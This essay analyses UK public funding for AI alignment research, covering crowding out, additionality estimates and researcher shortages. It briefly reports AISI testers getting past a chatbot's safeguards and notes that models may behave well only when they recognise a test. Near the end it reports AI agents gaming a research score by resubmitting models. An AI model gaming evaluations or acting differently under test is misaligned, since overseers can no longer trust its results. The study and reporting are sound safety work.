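Britain already has an alternative that needs no new law, the AI Security Institute. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. The £27 million in the Alignment Project would fund the institute for about five months. Dividing the institute's annual budget by 100 gives £660,000 per technical employee, although the budget also pays for other staff, operations and possibly some grants.

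AISI can study models that most grantees cannot, and it shares its findings directly with the companies that train them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the testers, says that developers try to fix the problems AISI finds and report back. AISI was also the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model when the company announced it in April 2026, and it released its findings six days later.

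This is much more direct than publishing a paper and hoping that a developer reads it. But Davies is describing his own team's work, and a company can patch one safeguard without solving the underlying problem. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its testing also focuses on misuse, such as hacking and biological weapons, so these successes are only weak evidence about what an in-house team could achieve in alignment.

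The extent of its access is also unclear. AISI says it gets privileged access to developers' approaches by working with them, but The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. AISI may know about some methods without seeing the data or the training process. This matters for alignment because a researcher studying why a model deceives people may need to know what it was trained on. AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot require developers to share more than they offer.

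AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies. It has good reasons to withhold instructions for getting past safeguards, but other researchers cannot check or extend work they never see. Anyone can use a grantee's published theorem, including developers with no relationship to AISI.

Retaining staff is another problem. AISI pays employees below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Some may see the job as a limited period of public service. The departures to Resolution show how quickly an in-house programme can lose its expertise, although they may have hurt the grant programme as well.

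Supporters of grants argue that government teams recruit researchers trained on grants. This is a good argument for funding doctorates in alignment, but a weaker one for funding the Alignment Project, which favours established researchers. AISI has also recruited from companies and the intelligence agencies, so it does not rely only on researchers trained on university grants.

The British government recently put much more money into its in-house teams. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in October, more than four times the value of the Alignment Project, to support its testing, research and work on technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents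 involving rogue AI agents. Some of the £120 million could go to outside researchers, since AISI expects to run more academic grant programmes. Ministers may also have wanted protection from immediate security threats, in which case the decision is weak evidence of how they rate alignment grants.

### What rules need from research

Most of the rules now under discussion concern testing rather than spending. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress in June 2026 to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and to let the government block dangerous releases. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and evaluation before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Because two leading developers say they want such rules, political effort may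 achieve more if it goes toward passing them than toward a grant programme, though the companies might still resist the details.

A testing rule also needs people to carry out the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. The New York Times puts CAISI's budget for this year at about $10 million. The Alignment Project's £27 million, around $36 million, would fund CAISI at that level for more than three years.

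However, better funding for testers would not give them a reliable test for alignment. Bengio and colleagues note that current evaluations can sometimes reveal dangerous abilities but cannot rule them out, and that an advanced model might behave well only because it recognises a test. They want developers to bear the burden of proof by presenting a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. A regulator could already demand one, but nobody yet knows what evidence should be sufficient for a model that may be hiding its intentions. Someone has to develop a method for showing that such a model is safe before a law can require its use, and developers have an interest in a standard that their own models can pass.

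## Whether other funders spend less when governments spend more

In theory, public grants could either add to other funders' spending or replace it, so supporters and sceptics can settle their disagreement only by measuring the effect. Economists have studied how companies and donors respond to public money in other fields since the 1950s. They estimate that each public dollar does anything from reducing private spending by a dollar to increasing it by a dollar. Much of the variation seems to depend on who receives the money and how easily they could have raised it elsewhere.

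### Why the effect is hard to measure

Governments and private funders both tend to spend more on promising fields. When biologists learned to splice genes, for example, drug companies and governments both had good reason to increase their spending on the subject. An analyst who saw both totals rise could conclude that public money had attracted private money, even if neither side had responded to the other. *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) gives this as one of several reasons to distrust simple comparisons. Alignment has the same problem, because governments and foundations both increased their funding as AI systems became more capable.

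Comparing organisations is no easier. A firm with excellent researchers tends to win government awards and also to spend heavily on its own research, so winners would outspend losers even if the awards had no effect. Comparing a firm's spending in the years before and after an award has the opposite bias. Firms often do preparatory research to qualify, so their spending rises before the money arrives, and the comparison misses that part of the increase.

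If public money raises researchers' pay, as Goolsbee found among American scientists and engineers, companies can spend more on the same amount of research.

The best studies therefore look for a change in public money that is unrelated to how promising the research is. Examples include a cut-off that separates two nearly identical applicants, a quirk in a funder's rules, and a change in a country's defence budget.

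### Thirty-three estimates

David and colleagues reviewed 35 years of these studies. In 11 of the 33 results they assembled, public money on balance replaced private research spending.

| Level of the data | Replacement found in US studies | In studies of other countries | In all studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, or parts of firms | 7 of 12 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 19 |
| Industries or whole countries | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 14 |
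| All levels | 9 of 21 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 33 |

Crowding out almost disappears in industry-level and country-level data. This could be a real effect, since a firm that wins an award might cut its own budget while its competitors learn from the results and expand theirs, and only industry-wide data would capture both reactions. But shared opportunities and rising pay would produce the same pattern, and the review does not settle which explanation is right.

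The results can also depend on which firms are studied. In 1957, Blank and Stigler compared 1,564 American firms and found that those with government contracts had a smaller share of their staff on privately funded research. The difference almost vanished when they looked only at firms that did some research, and among firms with more than 5,000 employees, those with contracts had the larger share.

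David and colleagues declined to calculate an average, because the studies cover such different programmes, decades and countries. Most of the studies concern contracts, in which a government buys research from a company for its own purposes, often defence. The Alignment Project mainly gives grants to universities and nonprofits.

The review also describes a model by David and Hall in which crowding in is more likely if governments account for a small share of all research, if they give grants rather than contracts, if higher pay quickly brings in more researchers, and if companies can expand their research a long way before its returns fall much. Alignment research seems to meet the conditions on size and grants. The whole Alignment Project, including its private money, is worth about 2% of what philanthropists may give to AI safety in 2026, based on the total from Manifund's list. It is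 much less clear how quickly higher pay would bring in more researchers. The model describes whole economies, so it gives some reason to expect crowding in but no estimate of its size in a field where one foundation provides more than half of the philanthropic money.

### Grants to small firms

The Small Business Innovation Research programme requires American federal agencies with large research budgets to set aside part of them for small firms. Two economists who studied the programme reached nearly opposite conclusions.

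Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that the awards replaced the firms' own spending dollar for dollar. Each award was worth about $500,000, and on average it reduced the firm's own research spending by about $530,000. Because firms with more employees win more awards, Wallsten used the size of each agency's small-business budget to estimate the effect, rather than just comparing winners with losers. Agencies have to spend this money, so a firm whose field is funded by an agency with a large budget will win more awards regardless of the firm's own plans.

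This estimate is much less precise than it sounds. The full dataset had 513 firms, but Wallsten explains in *The R&D Boondoggle* that only publicly traded companies had to reveal their research spending, which left 81 observations. His published figures imply a margin of error in which firms cut their own research spending by anywhere from about $80,000 to about $980,000 per award, or from 15% of the public money they received to almost twice that money. Publicly traded firms can also raise money by selling shares, so they needed the awards less than most small firms did.

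*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) used a better method, comparing firms just above and just below the cutoff for an award in the part of the programme run by the Department of Energy. Officials there rank the applicants in each competition without knowing where the cutoff will fall, because a separate office decides how many will receive money. According to Howell's earlier working paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19% and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. The benefits were largest for the youngest firms, and greater when venture capital was scarce.

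Winners of these early awards could apply for a further $1 million, which had almost no measurable effect. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a later NBER summary of her research, Howell adds that awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. Both economists may therefore be right about the firms they studied, since an award makes the most difference when the recipient has no other source of money.

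Another difference is that Wallsten measured what firms spent on research, while Howell measured whether investors later backed the firms. An investor who backs a grant winner may have less money left for other firms. Howell found no sign that winners harmed losers in the same competitions, but she does not claim that total investment in energy start-ups rose.

Frontier developers are like Wallsten's listed companies but far richer, and they don't receive grants from the Alignment Project. The closest match to Howell's young firms would be a new nonprofit, or an economist with no contacts among AI safety foundations. Grants to such applicants are probably the least likely to replace other money. LawZero could probably have raised the money elsewhere, because its founder, Bengio, is so well known as a scientist. AISI's preference for applicants with a track record may therefore have reduced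 how much the project's grants added to total funding, while improving the average quality of its research.

Howell thinks investors were probably willing to back the firms because the awards had paid for early tests showing that their technology worked. She thinks it less likely that investors treated an award as a seal of approval, because the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed. An alignment grant could have a similar effect if it paid for a first experiment that a foundation could examine before funding the next stage. This favours many small grants over a few large ones, if another funder is ready to continue the work.

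How tightly a call for proposals specifies its topics also matters. Howell and her co-authors compared two kinds of US Air Force competition and found that firms became more likely to attract venture capital after winning awards for ideas of their own choosing, while awards on tightly specified topics had no measurable effect. The Alignment Project was closer to the open kind, because it published a list of questions but also accepted work on threats and defences that AISI had not thought of.

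### When universities do the research

The studies of small-business awards measured spending by the firms that received the awards. In alignment, a government usually funds a university or nonprofit, and the question is whether a developer that received nothing changes its own budget. Studies of public funding in medicine are a closer match.

Toole's research on the American drug industry, which David and colleagues describe, compared public and private spending in seven areas of medical technology over 15 years. A 1% increase in the accumulated stock of publicly funded basic research led companies to spend about 0.5% more on their own research six to eight years later. With a similar delay in AI, the first Alignment Project grants would affect developers' budgets in 2032 at the earliest. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive long before then. But AI research moves faster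 than drug development, and developers can test a new training method within months.

David and colleagues also describe a study by Adams of 208 industrial laboratories. Publicly funded academic research led the laboratories to spend more on learning about academic research, but not on learning in general. If developers respond the same way, more outside alignment research would lead them to hire a few more people to read and test it, but their safety budgets would otherwise stay much the same.

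Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, took more care to rule out shared causes. Quirks in the peer-review rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) give some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. The study uses these differences to estimate that an extra $10 million of public money leads to 2.3 more private patents. The estimate differs between versions, and NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015) gives 3.1.

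This is good evidence that companies use public research, but it provides little evidence about crowding out. A company could obtain more patents from the same or a smaller budget if universities had done the expensive early work. Drug companies also have a reason to invest because they can patent what they build on public research, whereas an AI developer that improves on a published oversight method will usually find it harder to keep the benefit to itself.

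Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, measured private spending directly, using data on industries in many rich countries and on individual French firms. They relied on changes in defence research spending, which depend less on how promising an industry is. When government-funded research in an industry or firm rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5% to 6%. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, which is relevant to a British fund whose most important audience is American.

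An estimate in percentages can mislead when applied to a field where governments provide little of the money. If governments spent $50 million a year on alignment and everyone else spent $1 billion, the defence result would imply that a 10% rise in government spending, or $5 million, adds $50 million to $60 million of private spending. That would mean additionality of 11 to 13, which is not credible. The result comes from industries where governments are large funders and often large customers. A firm that wins a defence research contract may expect aircraft orders to follow, while a grant for learning theory offers no prospect of sales.

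ITIF, an American think tank that argues for more public research, cites a lower figure from an OECD study (ITIF 2020). The study found that each government dollar given to firms led to $1.70 of research on average, which would be an additionality of 1.7. This again concerns subsidies to the firms themselves, and ITIF chose the figure to support its case.

University researchers can also replace one funder with another. Howell and her co-authors followed people employed on research grants at 22 American universities and found that when federal funding fell, some researchers moved to private funders. These researchers then published less, especially basic research, but became twice as likely to be named on a patent. According to NBER, private funders use contracts to secure the results for themselves, while federal grants usually leave the results open.

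If a public alignment grant only replaces a company's money, total safety effort stays the same, but other researchers may be able to read and use the results. This advantage is smaller in a pooled fund like the Alignment Project, where publication rules vary by backer.

### Charities that stop asking for money

Many alignment researchers work at nonprofits that depend on donations, so research on charities may be a better guide than research on firms. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied more than 8,000 charities and found that government grants reduced donations by about 75% of the grants' value, mainly because the charities did less fundraising.

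NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011), a summary of an earlier version, reports that existing donors gave $41 more for every $1,000 grant. But the charity also spent $141 less on fundraising, which lost it $757 in donations, so its donations fell by a net $716. Counting the $141 it saved, the charity had about $425 more to spend on its charitable work.

Alignment nonprofits probably react differently. Most depend on a few foundations, and Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, so it will still notice an organisation that writes fewer proposals. But a foundation's staff know about an applicant's government grant and can offer less because of it, whereas someone who gives $50 to a local theatre is unlikely to know what the government gave it.

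Unlike the charities in the study, the Alignment Project's managers sought more money. They had £15 million and a long list of good proposals, and Irving appealed for additional funding. The grantees may behave more like ordinary charities. A small nonprofit with a year's funding from AISI has less reason to seek donors that year, and it could regret this because no second round is in sight.

The 75% measures crowding out at individual charities. It is likely to overstate how much a grant reduces foundations' total safety spending, because a foundation that withdraws from one safety project will probably fund another.

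Government money can also attract donors. Andreoni discusses Canadian data on this in NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*. People who gave directly to a charity gave more after it won a grant, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of quality. All of the fall in individual giving came from fundraising events. Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could reduce crowding out by requiring charities to match part of a grant with new donations. This rule could work for an established alignment nonprofit, but it would exclude newcomers with no donors, for whom a public grant probably adds most.

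### What the contributions to the Alignment Project show

OpenAI says that its £5.6 million lets the Alignment Project support more vetted projects. If each project costs £300,000 to £450,000, the money would pay for 12 to 19 of the 60.

This claim is probably true. Irving had said the fund was £13 million to £17 million short, and the new backers together brought in £12 million. Even with OpenAI's contribution, the fund raised less than he wanted, so OpenAI probably did not replace another backer who was ready to pay for the same projects.

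OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution may not have raised total safety effort by that amount. If OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money on its own alignment team or given it to other outside researchers, total safety effort would have been the same. The contribution is new only if the money would have gone to something else, such as training a more capable model. OpenAI says that it continues to advance its own safety research, but this could be true even if its safety budget were £5.6 million smaller than it would otherwise have been.

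OpenAI's motives might help show whether its contribution was new money for alignment. If the company gave because it thought outside theory was the best use of its alignment money, the contribution probably came from its alignment budget. If it gave partly to stay on good terms with the institute that tests its models, the money could have come from a public relations or government affairs budget, in which case it would be entirely new alignment funding. The published statements give only public-spirited reasons and don't name the budget.

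It is also uncertain how much of the contribution public money caused. The fund's pool of reviewed proposals may have attracted the company, much as a seal of approval would. Howell thought a seal of approval was unlikely to explain her results in energy. AISI's reviewers may well be better at spotting good research than the energy officials were, but nobody has tested this yet.

The other companies' contributions are harder to interpret, because the only public amount is the upper limit on the credits from AWS. Companies may have moved their outside giving to the Alignment Project from the industry's own safety fund, which the Frontier Model Forum runs. According to Manifund, that fund announced its most recent grantees in December 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft joined the Alignment Project two months later. The timing could equally be a coincidence, since the older fund had already spent most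 of its money.

Among the philanthropic backers, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives only to AI safety, so its contribution came out of money for other safety grants unless its donors gave extra. Schmidt Sciences funds many areas of science, so at least some of its share may be new to the field. In 2026 it also ran a separate joint call on multi-agent safety, worth up to $10 million, with the public funder ARIA, Google DeepMind and two other funders. Schmidt Sciences probably wouldn't have organised this if it wanted to withdraw wherever governments paid, but the call doesn't show what it would have spent on its own.

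Some donors make their gifts depend on other people's. At the launch of Lightcone Commons, Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders gave the same amount. He has also promised at least $5 million for a prize for safety inspections between AI companies, and a further $5 million to match other contributions. These terms suggest that a large donor will sometimes give more to a project because others are paying, which is the opposite of crowding out. However, they apply to any funder, not specifically to governments. Tallinn already gives tens of millions of dollars a year to reduce risks from AI, so a matched gift may only move money he would have given to the cause anyway.

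### The project's additionality

Calculating additionality, (G − F + D) / G, requires the amount of public money, G, which nobody has published. If the launch figures included the AWS credits, British public bodies provided less than £10 million, and the Canadian and Australian institutes may have added something. A reasonable working figure for all public money is £10 million. That leaves £17 million: £5.6 million from OpenAI, £5 million in credits, and £6.4 million from everyone else.

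All £17 million counts in D, the money drawn in. F includes any cuts by other funders, plus any part of the £17 million that the backers would have spent on safety anyway.

- **Favourable.** All £17 million is new, and no other funder cuts its safety spending.
- **Middling.** Half of OpenAI's money and half the value of the credits are new, which comes to £5.3 million. The other £11.7 million would have gone to safety anyway. Other funders also cut their safety spending by £3.75 million, half the rate that Andreoni and Payne found among charities.
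- **Unfavourable.** None of the £17 million is new, and other funders make cuts at the full rate, or £7.5 million.

| Assumption | Money drawn in (D) | Safety spending withdrawn (F) | Rise in total safety effort | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | £17m | £0 | £27m | 2.7 |
| Middling | £17m | £15.5m | £11.6m | 1.2 |
| Unfavourable | £17m | £24.5m | £2.5m | 0.25 |

The favourable case is hard to believe, because at least one backer funds only AI safety. The unfavourable case requires that every company took its contribution from money meant for safety, and that foundations left the field as fast as donors leave a single charity. A figure near 1 seems most likely, which would mean that the project raised total safety effort by about as much as governments paid. But the intermediate assumptions behind this figure are guesses, and small changes to them could easily give 0.8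 or 1.6.

The ratio also depends on the public share. If governments provided only £5 million, the favourable ratio would double to 5.4 and the middling one would rise to 1.7, even though the middling estimate of added total effort would fall to £8.4 million. A government can therefore make a pooled fund look more effective by contributing less to it, so the amount added in pounds is a safer guide to what the fund achieved.

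These figures also depend on the public money being new to safety work, as it would be if ministers would otherwise have spent it on hospitals or roads. If they would otherwise have given the £10 million to AISI's own researchers, it was already part of total safety effort, which would then rise by only about £1.6 million in the middling case.

### Data that would settle the question

The easiest improvement would be to list what each backer gave, separating cash, credits and investments. Companies could add what they spent on outside safety research in the years before and after they joined. Foundations could record each grant they turned down or reduced because they expected a government to pay. A few dozen such records would be more useful than any comparison of annual totals.

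The cancelled second round is also a natural experiment. Researchers who had planned to apply in the summer of 2026 lost the chance for reasons that probably had nothing to do with their ideas. If most of them found other money, public grants were easy to replace. But AISI cancelled the round just as Coefficient Giving was expanding rapidly, so the researchers may have found money more easily than in an ordinary year.

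The most direct test would compare applicants just above the award line with those just below it. The UK AI Security Institute has a record of the 41 proposals it shortlisted but did not fund. Suppose that over two years the winners near the line receive £450,000 each from the fund and £50,000 from other sources, while the near-misses each receive £150,000 from other sources. The winners have £350,000 more in total, so each pound of grant adds about 78p to a project's funding. To estimate the effect on the whole field, a researcher would also need to know what foundations did with the money the winners no longer needed.

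Wallsten proposed tracking applicants who narrowly missed funding in this way more than 25 years ago, and doing so has since become practical. Howell saw the Department of Energy's secret rankings by working there as an unpaid employee, and AISI could offer a researcher similar terms without publishing the names of rejected applicants. There is also a British precedent in Andreoni and Sarah Smith's study of more than 5,000 applications for lottery grants to charities.

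The main difficulty is the small sample. If 20 of the 41 unfunded projects went ahead with other money, the true rate for projects like these could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, and some of the 41 were presumably well below the funding cutoff. AISI could enlarge the sample by adding applicants who narrowly missed the shortlist, since it rejected about 700 at that stage. In a future round, it could also draw lots among proposals that its reviewers scored almost equally. The economist Adam Jaffe has suggested random selection for research grants of this kind, and AISI would lose little by it because its panel has no good reason to prefer one of these proposals to another.

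## Whether money or researchers are in short supply

A grant can be fully additional, raising total safety spending by its full value, and still produce little extra research, because research also needs people. If the number of capable alignment researchers is fixed for the next year or two, employers with new grants can only outbid one another for the same people, and much of the money goes to higher pay.

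### How pay absorbs a grant

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, starts from a simple identity. If people are the main input, spending on research (E) is the number of researchers (N) times their average pay (w):

E = N × w

A subsidy that raises total research spending (E) may raise the number of researchers (N), their wages (w) or both. Romer stresses that the problem of subsidies raising wages instead of the number of researchers is separate from crowding out, because it arises even when no other funder cuts its budget.

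Suppose a field employs 200 people at £100,000 a year each, for a total of £20 million a year. A government then adds £2 million in grants and other employers keep their budgets unchanged, so additionality is 1. The effect on research depends on how many new people join the field.

| New people who join | Average pay afterwards | People the grants employ | Of whom left other employers | Rise in researchers |
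|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £110,000 | 18 | 18 | 0% |
| 10 | £104,800 | 19 | 9 | 5% |
| 20 | £100,000 | 20 | 0 | 10% |

In the middle row, almost half of the £2 million goes to raises for people who already worked in the field. An official visiting the funded projects would see 19 researchers and could easily miss that nine of them had come from other alignment teams.

Moving people between employers can still be worthwhile. A researcher who leaves a developer to test a different approach adds variety, even though the field is no larger. Higher pay might also draw people away from making models more capable. But a government that justifies its funding by the added variety has to believe that it can allocate researchers better than the market does, and Romer notes that even strong supporters of research subsidies hesitate to claim this.

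### Evidence from American research spending

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) compared federal research spending with scientists' pay in the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose work was closely related to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not get the same increases, so a general rise in engineers' pay is unlikely to explain the result.

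According to Romer, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984, and Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Companies without federal money had to pay the higher salaries too, so they could afford less research of their own. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

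If the same correction for higher pay applied to the Alignment Project, the middle estimate of its additionality would fall from 1.2 to between 0.8 and 0.9. The true correction is probably smaller, because the American government was a dominant employer of defence scientists, whereas the Alignment Project is a minor buyer in a market where developers set the pay. The 1980s build-up presumably also increased demand for engineers to build aircraft, which would have raised their pay even without more research.

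The supply of researchers also grows over time, partly through recruitment from abroad. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines the years 1998 to 2003, when the NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Laboratories hired many more postdoctoral researchers, a large share of them born outside the United States, but the paper found no clear evidence that the doubling raised scientific output. The Alignment Project can recruit from abroad even more easily, because its grantees don't have to move.

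### What the rejected applications show

The Alignment Project received 800 applications for 60 grants, which shows that many people wanted money but doesn't prove that money, rather than researchers, was in short supply. An expression of interest was short, so even someone with a small chance of a large grant had good reason to write one. A fund could reject 90% of its applicants whether most of the proposals were excellent or most were hopeless, because the number of rejections depends on the budget and on how many people apply.

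A rejection rate is a poor measure of applicants' quality, as NIH figures show. Between 2003 and 2006, applications from previously funded researchers rose from 16,325 to 19,822, while awards to them fell from 5,730 to 4,677. Their success rate dropped from 35% to 24%. The agency had less to spend, and Freeman and Van Reenen explain that researchers respond to fewer awards by submitting more proposals, so the drop probably doesn't mean that these scientists had become worse. Only 28% of first-time winners in 2007 had succeeded with their original proposal, so most had been rejected at least once.

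The shortlist is better evidence, because AISI's specialists had already screened its 101 proposals. The 41 that missed out on funding are the strongest sign that more money would have paid for more good research. But the final panel may have rejected some of them on quality, since it examined proposals in far more depth than the first reviewers could. Irving also praised the shortlist while appealing for funds, so he had a reason to be generous.

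Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a new funding scheme for AI safety projects, received 581 applications in 2026 and screened out 143. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but it had only $1 million and funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost roughly $1.8 million, or about 0.2% of the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit this year. A lack of money in the field as a whole is therefore unlikely to be why they went unfunded.

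### Signs that people are scarce

Money for AI safety has grown much faster than the number of people who work on it. Stephen McAleese, who tallies staff at AI safety organisations, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, twice his estimate for 2022. That is growth of about 26% a year, while Coefficient Giving's commitments have been growing several times faster. Some of this money will buy computing power or last for several years, but a field that grows by a quarter each year would struggle to spend it without raising pay.

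Training programmes can add junior researchers fairly quickly. MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors for about three months, planned to take 120 fellows in the summer of 2026, equal to a fifth of McAleese's estimate for the whole technical field. Three months is enough to learn to run experiments under supervision, but not to learn to lead a group. Each fellow also takes up some of a mentor's time.

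Anthropic can afford almost any salary, yet its researchers write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) that alignment progress is "bottlenecked by human researchers" and that they have far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. If a company with Anthropic's budget cannot hire enough researchers, a university with a one-year grant will find it harder still. However, the statement introduces a study of automated research, which a shortage of human researchers makes more attractive.

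Developers' pay adds to the difficulty. The packages that many AISI staff turned down were worth many times their government salaries. A later Anthropic study paid its human participants $150 an hour for a short research task, a rate equivalent to about $300,000 (£225,000) a year. At that rate, an average Alignment Project grant would cover one researcher for 16 to 24 months, before overheads.

The evidence that researchers are leaving for developers consists of individual cases, such as Boaz Barak's move from Harvard to alignment work at OpenAI. Irving moved the other way. Without a count of moves in both directions, nobody can say how many researchers nonprofits and universities are losing on balance.

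Coefficient Giving seems to receive too few proposals from people who could lead the projects it wants to fund. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which lists AI safety initiatives it would like founders to start and offers funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. This shortage of founders can exist alongside AISI's 41 unfunded proposals, because people can want research funding without wanting to start an organisation. A mathematician might, for example, want a year away from teaching.

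People who can judge proposals may be scarcer than money or researchers. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, and by November Manifund could find no named successor. Schmidt Sciences had also not announced winners from any of the three calls for proposals it closed between May and August, although it had promised decisions on two of them by the summer. The departure may not have caused the delay, but researchers waiting for a decision can be short of money even when their funder has plenty.

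This suggests that some newcomers and small projects lacked money, while the field as a whole lacked experienced leaders. If so, more grants of the same kind would do more to help those newcomers and projects than to ease the shortage of leaders.

### Short grants and newcomers

A sudden increase in funding is a poor way to enlarge a field. Freeman and Van Reenen explain why with a standard model in which this year's researchers are the new entrants plus everyone who stayed from last year:

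K(now) = I + (1 − δ) × K(last year)

A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% a year needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. To grow to 1,200 in a single year, it has to recruit 250 people. The next year it needs only 60 to stay at 1,200, so most of those who began training during the boom will find no job. If the field instead grows by 40 people a year, it recruits between 90 and 98 people a year for five years, and recruitment then falls to 60.

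Growth in the NIH's budget slowed abruptly after 2003. The budget barely rose in cash terms and fell after inflation, while the postdocs it had helped to train competed for almost the same number of senior posts. The Alignment Project is far smaller, but it also funded one group of researchers and then cancelled the second round it had promised, and people deciding whether to leave a secure job for alignment will notice that.

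Grants of 6 to 24 months make the problem worse. A good postdoc may be unwilling to move countries for a nine-month contract, especially if a developer offers a permanent job. The UK AI Security Institute's allowance for recruitment time doesn't solve this, because the new researcher still has no job when the grant ends. Short grants work best for paying for the time of someone who already has a permanent post.

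AISI's interest in other disciplines therefore makes sense. Even if the number of alignment researchers is fixed, the world has many mathematicians and economists, and hiring a few dozen of them won't noticeably raise their pay. This moves the programme towards the bottom row of the table in the earlier example, where the grants add people without poaching any.

Bringing in professors from other fields only partly avoids the shortage of researchers. Newcomers need someone to explain which problems matter and what alignment researchers have already tried, and AISI's research sponsors came from the same small group of specialists that developers want to hire. The professor's old field also loses some of a good researcher's time, although society may gain if alignment is more urgent.

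Some funders now pay people to move into the field. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. In 2026 it has also made more than 1,200 small grants of various kinds, averaging about $7,000. Romer would probably approve, since he argued that governments should subsidise the supply of scientists as well as the demand for them. The Alignment Project excludes training costs, so it mostly subsidises demand.

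### AI agents as researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research, the supply of researchers is no longer fixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study from August, is the most relevant test so far. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of users, and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

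For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one high-end chip. It then saw its score and tried again. The agents shared their results and code. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it significantly damaged the trained model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

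The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

Share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the study combined their results with a geometric mean. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't score well by excelling at only one test.

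The leading methods beat the untrained models on all ten problems, including on a test the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for a further check also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a part of the study closer to a developer's real work, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score in a simulated audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. These results cover only the ten chosen problems.

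The study also recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written about at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study's researchers then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people attempted, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

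The contest was very uneven, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The people submitted ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could learn from each failure. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. A fairer test would give the humans the same 48 hours and the same chips. The agents' low cost is still impressive. Model fees were about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 plus the chips, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

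The human ideas did not help much as starting points either. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Wen and colleagues had earlier found that nine agents were faster and more successful when assigned different directions. That study used an older model and a different problem, so it is unclear whether human guidance has become less valuable or was just less useful for these ten problems.

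Methods that score well in a small experiment may not work as well in a real product. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, AI agents recovered 97% of the performance that a strong model loses when a weaker one supervises it. Two researchers who spent a week adjusting existing methods recovered 23%. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

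Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating could be more difficult to catch.

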